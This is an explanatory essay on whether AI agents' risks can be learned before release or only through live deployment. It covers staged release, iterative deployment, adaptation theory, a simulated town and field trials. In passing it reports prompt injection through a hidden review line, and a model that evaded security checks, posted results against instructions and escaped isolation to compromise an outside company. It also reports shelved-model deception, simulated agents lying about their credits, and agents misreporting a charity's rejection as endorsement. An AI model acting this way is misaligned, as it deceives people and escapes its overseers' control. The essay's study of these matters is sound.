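# What society learns only from AI agents in live use

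## AI agents, live deployment and the question of what it teaches

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools towards a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents write and run code, fill in web forms, answer email, move files and spend money. Older technologies have established security routines, insurance policies, court rulings and users who have a sense of when to double-check. For agents, these are still new or missing, because agents became common products only in 2025 and 2026. How much of this can people build in advance, and how much has to wait for live deployment, meaning the use of agents on real tasks with real accounts, data or money? The answer affects how fast developers should release agents, and to whom.

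### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot returns an answer and stops. The user of an agent instead delegates a task of many steps, and the system inspects files, runs commands and creates documents on its own, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues explain in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Two engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Building effective agents* that agents are typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

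Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a hotel for a conference in Lyon, for at most 150 euros a night, and to tell the organiser where she will stay. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, sends the model her request and a list of tools for searching the mailbox, opening messages, loading web pages, filling in forms, paying and sending email. The model outputs a short text that names one tool and gives the details for using it, perhaps a mailbox search for "Lyon conference". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which then names the next tool. Over repeated rounds, the agent finds the dates, loads the hotel's website, completes the form, pays and writes to the organiser. It stops when the model outputs a message that the task is done, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

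In this loop, the agent reads text written by strangers, including the organiser's message, the hotel's page and the guest reviews. The model receives their words in the same stream as the user's request. If someone has hidden a line in a review telling AI agents to forward the user's mail, the model may treat it as an instruction. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

After the model chooses a tool and before the harness runs it, a permission system applies rules and checks to decide whether the action runs, is blocked or needs a person's approval. It might allow a mailbox search, forbid deleting messages and ask the user before any payment. A payment spends money and can also create obligations, since a non-refundable booking binds the user even if she would never have picked that hotel.

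A mistake in one round of the loop can also affect later rounds. If the model misreads the date in the second round, the woman will end up with a paid room in the wrong week, even if every later step goes smoothly. Anthropic warns of such compounding errors and recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where mistakes have no real consequences.

The same design limits what that testing can cover. Anthropic's engineers distinguish agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the possible steps in advance. A tester can walk through each path of a workflow, but an agent's path depends on what the mailbox and the web pages contain. The engineers recommend agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps a task will take. Much of the disagreement over live deployment is about how well a tester can imitate such unpredictable conditions.

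### Stages of exposure

Developers usually release an agent in stages. In closed testing, staff and hired specialists try the agent on invented tasks with dummy accounts. In limited internal use, employees use it for some of their real work on the company's own systems. A restricted preview opens it to chosen customers or researchers, often with limits on how much they may do. General release opens it to anyone who signs up, including people who want to abuse it.

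The early history of GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, illustrates the middle of this sequence. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published by OpenAI, reports that the company began with a private beta, piloted unfamiliar uses with a few customers, and set quotas and rate limits.

Live deployment starts with internal use, well before public release, but people often offer evidence for the value of real use as if it were evidence for general release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed. The company then paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored limited access. OpenAI counts this in favour of iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successively stronger systems and using each release to prepare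 for the next. The episode equally supports keeping agents inside the company for longer.

Still, some problems don't show up in the early stages. Employees of an AI company know the product unusually well and have little reason to steal from one another. Preview customers are strangers, but the developer picked them. Only general release brings in careless, confused and criminal users in their natural proportions. It is also the hardest stage to undo. A developer can suspend an agent that runs on its own servers, though customers may depend on it by then. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

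### From GPT-2 to agents at work

Staging of this kind has a well-known starting point in GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in convincing prose. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that this approach, which they called staged release, gives time between versions to analyze risks and benefits. OpenAI went on to release larger versions, and released the largest in November 2019.

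When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2 at the end of the nine months, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its more specific findings came from two studies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. The small gap made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Neither study required the public to have the model. Public use mostly added the lack of strong evidence of misuse, and this was for a system that could not take actions.

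The meaning of the episode is disputed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) presented the company's initial refusal to release GPT-2 as the product of an older outlook, which expected a sudden leap to very powerful AI and so treated weak systems with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, Fortune (2025) reported. He also argued that the post tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

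OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020 and released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public in 2022. Both at first produced text, and a person had to decide what to do with it. Coding agents could act on their own output. OpenAI first released its agent Codex in April 2025, and by September the programmer Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, described Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as tools that ran the code they were writing, corrected their errors and tried experiments. Programming suited agents because a program either passes its tests or fails them, so agents could use the results to check their work.

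Agents next took on office work. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (June 2026) reports that about a fifth of Codex users were knowledge workers, who used it to produce spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Other agents worked through a web browser, clicking and typing on sites designed for people. Companies launch and retire these products quickly. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that on a single day in July 2026, OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, launched a general agent called ChatGPT Work and began to retire its browser, Atlas.

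By 30 September 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users, compared with over 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). In February, Codex had fewer than a million. That growth took less time than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and few courts, insurers or legislatures work that quickly. People also gave agents larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who handed over at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A study of how people used agents in January would therefore have described something rather different from how they used them in June.

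### Who does the learning

The phrase "we learn from deployment" does not specify who learns. The developer learns where the system fails, which safeguards hold, and which tests were too easy. It can turn a failure into a new test within days and change the product for every user at once. What it learns stays private unless it chooses to publish or the law requires it to report.

Society also learns from live agents, as attackers, users, courts, insurers and regulators change their conduct in response. The protective part of this is called adaptation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define it as adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected harm from AI, while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they spread. Staged release falls outside their definition because it changes how widely capabilities spread. They compare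 the distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building for a hotter climate.

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptations by when they interrupt a harm. In the case of the hidden instruction in the hotel review, avoidance makes the attempt less attractive, for example through a law that punishes people for planting such text. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, as when a company keeps its most sensitive mail out of the agent's reach. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as when a bank refunds a fraudulent payment. Different people are responsible for each of these measures, and they are all separate from a developer's fix to its own product.

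They also allow for adaptation before harm as well as after it. Their example of adaptation over time is road safety in Britain, where pedestrian deaths rose and then fell, partly because walkers grew more careful and partly because of speed limits and public campaigns. The example gives some support to both sides. Nobody wrote good traffic law before there was traffic, but many people died while the law caught up, and speed limits took deliberate effort as well as experience.

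Some members of society seem almost inherently dependent on live use. A court needs a dispute before it can rule, and an insurer prefers to see some losses before it sets a price. Regulators are less dependent on it because they can write rules from forecasts if they are willing to be wrong. Attackers also learn from live use, and they gain far more from studying a popular agent than an obscure one. What they learn leaves everyone else worse off, so more learning across society does not necessarily mean more safety.

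### Discovery and adoption

The claim that society learns something *only through deployment* can refer to discovery, where the knowledge did not exist until agents were in live use, or to adoption, where the knowledge existed, perhaps in print, but nobody who could act on it did so until then. The two look the same to a casual observer because in both cases agents are released, something goes wrong, and practice improves.

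GPT-3 is a fairly clear case of discovery through live use. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and it capped the length of the model's output because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long articles. It then caught hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. A pilot showed that the length caps had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI had not foreseen some of the misuse, and had foreseen other kinds but expected less of them. The unexpected amount also counts as a discovery, because how often people will misuse a model is a separate fact from whether they can, and it is hard to learn in a laboratory.

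At first sight, prompt injection looks more like adoption. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes that it predates agents. Agents made it more dangerous, since an attack that once produced a bad answer could now send an email or alter a company's systems.

Neither case by itself shows that society could have learned something only from live use. A user may find a previously unknown fault in the first week of release that one more afternoon of testing would have found. That is a discovery, but it gives no reason to have released the agent that week. To show that deployment was necessary, one has to check whether anyone had described the problem beforehand, and then whether any feasible test would have revealed it. The first check relies on dates and documents, but the second requires judgement, which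 hindsight distorts because almost every failure looks easy to test for once it is known.

The two meanings also call for different remedies. If discovery is the obstacle, someone has to put agents into real conditions, and the question is then how few people can be exposed and how easily the developer can withdraw the agents. If adoption is the obstacle, people need a motive to act. Live failures can supply one, but so might a legal duty, an insurer's condition or a sufficiently embarrassing public demonstration, none of which requires someone to be harmed first.

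Views on releasing agents fall roughly into three camps. OpenAI and others who favour learning through release hold that real use reveals failures no test will catch, and that gradual exposure gives society the time and the reason to adapt. A second camp, which favours learning before release, holds that testing, simulation and the experience of older fields can supply most of the same knowledge without exposing the public to those failures. A third camp worries about normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept breaches of its own safety standard because nothing bad has yet followed. This camp expects a run of small agent failures to make people more comfortable with danger.

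## The case for learning through release

OpenAI has published the fullest argument for learning through release. The company aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and its argument depends on whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world, but that it now expected the first AGI to be one in a series of steadily more useful systems.

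Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems improve in steps, each a moderate advance on the last.
2. After a moderate step, the new system fails in much the same ways as the old one, so most of what people learned from the old one still applies.
3. Some failures appear only when people use a system for real purposes.
4. The failures of present systems are small enough for society to absorb.
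5. Developers should therefore release each system, study it in use and apply the lessons to the next.

The case for learning through release assumes that successive AI systems fail in similar ways. OpenAI never quite states this premise, and its caution that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones weakens it. If AGI arrived in a sudden jump, the premise would be false, because years with toy systems would teach little about AGI. OpenAI accepts that in that case people could only practise for the AGI moment.

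Critics doubt that the steps are so moderate. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, given proper precautions. But he expects phase changes, when precautions that used to work stop working, and thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 may already have been examples of abrupt progress.

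So a smooth curve of test scores would not settle the matter. A model could get steadily better at writing code until it was able to escape the sandbox that held its predecessor, and the sandbox's value would then drop suddenly.

A forecast by OpenAI's chief scientist also makes continuity harder to rely on. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes how reasoning models went from early promising results to carrying out research projects in three years, and expects jumps at least as large in the next few years. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's premise, since a large change over a few years can still arrive in many small releases, but it leaves less time to learn between them.

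### Time and first-hand experience

In a 2023 statement, OpenAI argued that society, as well as developers, can learn from release. It wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides personally, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It said this also lets people work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes planning without real-world experience hard, and it hoped that releasing weaker versions would leave fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

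The company's April 2026 principles give society a more explicit role in this. Euronews (2026) compared them with the 2018 version and reported that society now needs to contend with, understand and integrate "each successive level of AI capability".

Delaying release can give society time, but not experience with AI agents. A legislator whose own agent has booked a hotel for the wrong week probably has a better idea of what to regulate than one who has read a briefing on the subject. OpenAI's claim is therefore stronger about experience than about time.

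Whether release gives society more time to adapt depends on how it affects the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mainly set off a surge of use, interest and spending on AI, and brought OpenAI capital and attention. If he is right, the release gave the public practice with a weak system but also made stronger systems arrive sooner. OpenAI cites the practice as a reason for release without accounting for this acceleration.

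### What only real use supplies

A developer that wants to know how safe its hotel-booking agent is can hire specialists to attack it. They will find weaknesses, but they work to a brief and stop when the contract ends. Thieves' choices reveal which weaknesses are worth exploiting, because thieves work for what they can steal. Outsiders still know little about those choices. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how people with harmful aims actually use AI.

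Ordinary users also behave differently when something is at stake. A test participant with a dummy card loses nothing by approving a bad payment. A traveller spending her own money might check every detail, or she might check nothing if her train leaves in five minutes. Researchers can reproduce time pressure in a laboratory more easily than the risk of losing one's own money.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) explains that the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can calculate and insure against, from uncertainty, which they can't. The developer can measure in a sandbox how often the agent picks the wrong week. But the loss from that mistake depends on who was travelling and why, and only a record of real bookings will show it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about probability. Car insurers can set prices because they can count a large class of past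 accidents, but nobody has an equivalent for AI risk.

Disputes are even harder to simulate. If an AI agent books a hotel room, the hotel might refuse a refund, the customer might deny having authorised that room, and the developer might point to its terms of service. Lawyers could argue the case in a mock trial, but the result would bind nobody, and neither side would have spent its own money looking for the best argument.

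A restricted preview with real accounts could supply some of this information. It would produce a few real losses and disagreements, though it would attract few thieves. But the public learns little from the losses it bears in real use unless someone records them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, takes its cases from news reports, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this biases the selection. They want policymakers to make gathering evidence a goal in its own right and to monitor how people use AI and where it fails.

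### Wildavsky on trial and error

The general form of this argument is older than today's AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with technological danger. Under anticipation, a central authority slows or blocks trials to prevent errors. Under resilience, many people try things quickly, and society learns from its errors how to recover in better shape. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better.

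Wildavsky reasoned, as Short reports it, that nobody can be sure in advance what a new technology will do. He added that the same objects can bring both safety and harm, so banning them removes both. For example, the reference site Contemporary Thinkers explains in its account of his work that if regulators forbid a slightly toxic substance with a long record of use, manufacturers may switch to one that is much less well understood. He therefore thought a policy should be judged by its net benefit, rather than by whether it causes any harm.

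Wildavsky also proposed the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a system's stability depends on its parts taking risks. If the parts never face risks, the system loses its ability to adapt to new dangers. People must therefore "sample the unknown in small doses" to keep themselves able to cope. By this reasoning, a firm that lets its staff book travel with AI agents will learn to cap the company card, spot a bad booking and get money back before anyone proposes letting an agent run the payroll.

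He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Where they had only the prediction or only the remedy, he still leaned towards resilience. Prompt injection fits this second case quite well, since developers knew of it before agents became common but did not know how to stop it.

Wildavsky also recognised a limit that matters more for powerful AI. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if a situation were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. His theory thus supports releasing agents only as long as society can recover from their errors. When OpenAI calls the present stakes relatively low, it assumes that society can do so.

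Short accepted much of this but argued that adding up benefits and harms across society ignores who receives each, and that the prospect of vague future gains is unlikely to comfort people injured by other people's errors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made the same complaint about OpenAI, telling Nolan that its approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Short also thought that Wildavsky undervalued theory, because poor theoretical understanding may be why experience predicts so badly.

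Short also points out that backup systems and competing firms divide up a risk only if they fail independently, which matters especially for agents. Wildavsky had in mind many small, separate trials, but a developer that releases an agent to tens of millions of people gives them all the same model, so one flaw can appear everywhere on the same day. A staged release to a few thousand customers is much closer to what he recommended.

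### Resilience as preparation

Narayanan and Kapoor adopt the idea of resilience for AI, but their version depends less on waiting for errors. They start with four ways of governing a new technology, taken from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens: risk analysis and precaution, which operate before harm occurs, and liability and resilience, which operate mostly after it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the first two a poor fit for AI because its risks are so hard to ascertain before deployment. But their definition of resilience includes acting early to limit later damage, for instance by building warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping software developers use AI to find vulnerabilities in their own software.

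They hold that most of these measures would help however AI develops. The exceptions, they say, are steps such as releasing open models, which would give more people the means of defence if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend taking such steps cautiously and being ready to change course.

In May 2026 the pair defended this position for the Knight First Amendment Institute against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies sell. Their main precedent is cybersecurity. When worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars in damage, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at distributing fixes, rather than restricting access to computers.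 Tools that could find vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match came later. They were free to everyone, but defenders got more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition caused harm. For a time attackers had the advantage, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might plausibly have reduced the damage. They also expect AI to pose a real risk to under-defended places such as schools, hospitals and small public agencies.

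Their argument is chiefly against relying on restriction, rather than for release in general, because they think restriction gains a few months at most before models with similar abilities are available to download. They welcome measures that give defenders more time, including well-run government evaluations before deployment. Release creates a reason to build defences but does not fund them, and they admit that resilience needs investment from many different bodies, which American government has been slow to provide.

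### The overhang argument

Supporters of release also argue that keeping agents in the laboratory until they are safe would create a capability overhang, meaning ability that has built up in models but is not yet in use. Suppose models double in ability every six months. If developers release agents at each doubling, the public adjusts to four doublings over two years, but if they hold agents back for those two years, it has to adjust to a sixteenfold change all at once. People would then face strong agents without having practised on weak ones. No bank would have refunded an agent's mistaken payment, and no user would have learned when to double-check an agent's work.

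The argument depends on the assumption that developers will eventually release what they hold back, whether by choice or because a competitor releases something similar. Kapoor and Narayanan made much the same point about restrictions on access, warning that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat them and that the damage would be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". The assumption is fair for a lone developer but weaker for an international agreement.

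The overhang argument also depends on models improving at the same rate while nobody outside the developer uses them. An overhang grows when release stops but training continues, so if training also slows, the overhang grows more slowly or not at all. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a slowdown. In August 2026 the company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of such training remained on hold. Release also brings in money for training, so holding agents back might slow the models too. The argument is therefore a strong objection to a developer training at full speed and sharing nothing, but a weak one to a general slowdown.

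Even where an overhang builds up, practice on weak agents is useful only if its lessons apply to strong ones. Defenders can also prepare without general release, during the adaptation buffer, which is the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI's best documented evidence for its doctrine of learning through release is a model whose internal use it suspended and then restored. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a barrier, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it.

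There were two general kinds of failure. In one case, the model bypassed limits on its outside access and posted its results publicly, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another, it evaded a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they were poorly suited to a model whose purpose became clear only over a long sequence of actions.

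After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has looked at it. When the company replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but the replays were few and did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

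OpenAI's old tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. The company could perhaps have guessed that a model built to run for days would need longer tests, but not easily which ones to write. The episode supports that claim, which is weaker than OpenAI's own conclusion that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. At least one of the failures, the unauthorised posting, happened during an internal evaluation, which is close to a test.

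The episode is weak evidence for public release, because no criminals probed the model and no customer sued. Outsiders learned about the failures from a written account, which suggests that society can learn some lessons without being exposed to the agent.

Internal use can also harm people outside the company, however. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, but other researchers had already seen and used the results. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a far more serious case, in which models running with reduced safeguards during internal security tests broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI has since moved one of its checks to an earlier stage. It requires an evaluation of its Astra models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions, before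 wider use even inside the company (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### Brundage's objection

In March 2025, Miles Brundage praised most of an OpenAI post but attacked its passage on GPT-2, Nolan reports. His complaint concerned both the history and the burden of proof.

Brundage maintained that the staged release of GPT-2 foreshadowed iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. The record mostly supports him, since the 2019 paper on staged release gave much the same reasons that OpenAI now gives for its releases in general. The company has also moved towards his account. In the version of the post that Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI said it "didn't release the model", but it later changed this to say that it *initially* didn't. Altman wrote in *Our principles* in April 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but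 had led the company to discover iterative deployment.

Mowshowitz disputes Altman's description of the fears about GPT-2 as "misplaced," arguing that they look silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew in 2019 what a freely downloadable GPT-2 would do, and OpenAI released it in stages to find out while the company could still turn the model off.

The burden of proof is the more important issue. Brundage called the post's apparent demand for overwhelming evidence a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. A developer that learns about dangers mainly by releasing systems, and holds one back only on strong evidence of danger, will tend to get that evidence after the release.

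The best reply begins with OpenAI's own commitments. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that a model's risks might become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It might then restrict the model to secure settings or trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. In its 2023 statement, the company had already promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of risks and benefits shifted.

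OpenAI's later conduct fits those exceptions. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI did not wait for the model to harm anyone outside the company. On the same day, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That rule would shift the burden of proof from critics to the developer, who would have to show that continuing is safe.

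This responds better to Brundage's fear about what OpenAI would do than to his criticism of what the company wrote. OpenAI made the change eighteen months later, after its models had broken into another company's systems, and in doing so adopted the principle he was defending. The change is incomplete, because OpenAI describes full safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

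Kapoor and Narayanan's essay offers a more principled defence of the original burden. They argue that restricting people's freedom to prevent an anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than restricting it in response to a demonstrated one, because there is no clear evidence that the anticipated harm will come. But they are writing about governments that restrict companies. A company that delays its own product takes away nobody's liberty, and if it makes the wrong decision about release, strangers will bear part of the harm. For now, the companies also decide what counts as enough evidence. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks.

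## The case for learning before release

The adaptation buffer is the period before a new AI capability spreads beyond its first developers, and people can use it to prepare without a public release. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for making the most of this period in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models indefinitely from people who would misuse them.

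Toner thinks that can't work because, although training the best model keeps getting more expensive, matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wanted to stop anyone from using AI to attack a power grid would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a big enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

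She would rather use the delay to prepare. Governments could tell the operators of power and water systems what is coming, get new capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Developers can lengthen the delay by holding back openly downloadable versions for some months, and better forecasts can help people notice the danger and start preparing earlier.

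The buffer is short, at least for hacking. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A software company can fix a lot in half a year, but a hospital can hardly replace its computers in that time. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short.

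She also limits the argument to misuse. She writes that societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would help with such machines. This limit matters for agents because if one oversteps its instructions without anyone misusing it, the first people exposed may be those testing it, and holding back the public release gives them no buffer.

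### Preparing for an agent that steals

The avoidance, defence and remedy that Bernardi and colleagues distinguish offer a way to decide what to do with the time.

Suppose a criminal uses an agent to steal designs from an arms manufacturer by sending its engineers individually tailored messages. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a very similar case. For avoidance, the company can make the attempt harder by keeping its engineers' names and contact details off the web, and the state can make it riskier by credibly threatening punishment. For defence, the company can train its staff to spot such messages, install software that flags them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. As a remedy in case the agent still gets in, the company can plant false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that whoever buys the designs cannot rely on them.

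Even the remedy has to be in place before the theft, and none of these measures requires releasing the agent to the public. The company can also test some of them in advance, for example by sending its own staff fake messages and counting how many click. But it can't learn from such tests how many criminals will try, so it has little idea how much to spend.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. Some of the information this requires exists before release, such as test results and records of large training runs. They do not claim that preparation can replace live use, however. They also want usage statistics and incident reports, and they recommend staged release. As an example of early action, they describe how two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure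 because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. But they also cite smoking, which society took decades to act on after people widely understood the harm.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Most tests of agents last minutes or hours, but a company may leave an agent running for weeks among agents that other people control. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI built a simulated town to observe agents over that longer period.

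Researchers ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents, and changed only the language model that ran the agents. The agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, which let them send messages, write diaries, hit one another and set fire to buildings. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. At the town hall, agents could propose new rules or sanctions, which took effect in the simulation if 70% of voters agreed. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

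| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Theft, violence and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Extreme, rising throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead within four days | Extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Low | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Medium, levelling off | 12 |

Agents in the Claude town broke none of the rules on theft, violence and arson, and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. But they repeatedly told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would shut down without a gift, when the town's ledger showed that they had credits to spend. The last column counts 18 deceptions, which excludes 11 that were part of experiments the agents had declared. A test that looked only for crimes would have missed the deception and made the Claude town look like the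 safe one.

The main advantage of a simulation is its complete record of events. The researchers had an AI classifier flag possible deceptions, then checked each one against that record. In the mixed town, they confirmed only 12 of the 28 flagged. Some of the others were true reports of another agent's theft or arson. Few victims of a misbehaving agent in live use will have such a complete record to check.

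The result that matters most for testing came from the mixed town, where Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% when they lived only with one another. If that holds more widely, a developer that tests its agent alone may overestimate or underestimate how often it breaks rules. Akkil and colleagues repeated each condition and saw the same broad pattern, but they report figures from one run of each. They also used the developers' cheaper models, and they call their findings illustrations, not rankings.

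The agents' actions in the towns also had no consequences outside the simulation, and nobody knows whether an agent that steals credits from a simulated neighbour would steal from a customer. The study shows that long runs and mixed groups of agents bring out behaviour that short tests miss, which is a reason to run longer tests before release. But its results can't be used to estimate how often the same behaviour would occur in an office.

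### A village of volunteers

Field trials test agents with real people. In June 2026 the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Northern California, offered a personal agent to everyone staying more than a day. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* is the organisers' own account of the trial, which they called Agent Village. The agents could read the village calendar, sign users up for events, look for people their users might like to meet, and negotiate introductions with other people's agents.

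The village ended up with 239 agents. People mostly asked them practical things, such as where dinner was. The matching system found 9,688 possible connections between residents and suggested 572 of them to the people involved, and 147 led to a conversation. When two agents agreed on an introduction, their negotiation typically took about five seconds, while the two humans took a median of 20 hours to say yes.

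Some failures were familiar, such as one agent inventing a summary of its user and others attributing ideas to their users that they had never had. Other failures happened only because many people were using agents. When dozens of people tried to set up agents at once during a workshop, the system could not handle the load. Agents that each served their own user together used up the village's shared credits. People received introductions faster than they could follow them up, and one resident found arranging the meetings a burden in itself.

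Residents also created AI representatives, which divided $10,000 of community money among proposals that included a sauna and filament for 3D printers. The residents did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded. One resident said their representative had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. The lack of confirmation did little harm in the village, though it would be serious with a pension fund, and the organisers learned that they needed a step for people to approve such decisions.

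This is fairly good evidence that a trial with consenting participants can reveal social problems that no single tester would meet, but weak evidence of how common those problems are. Residents sent about 20 messages per agent over the month, and many of them were technically skilled people who enjoyed experiments. Presumably few of them were inclined to steal, and nobody's livelihood depended on the result. The trial also had no comparison group. The organisers want the next one to compare decisions led by humans, decisions led by agents with human approval, and a mixture.

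The consent of people who join an experiment doesn't cover outsiders whom the agents contact. The similarly named AI Village is a separate, long-running project in which agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals with their own email accounts. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. During a project on global poverty, the agents pitched a benefits checker to charities, and Heifer International replied with a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded this as support. By the end, they were telling other people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Neither Heifer nor the people who received those messages had agreed to take part in an experiment.

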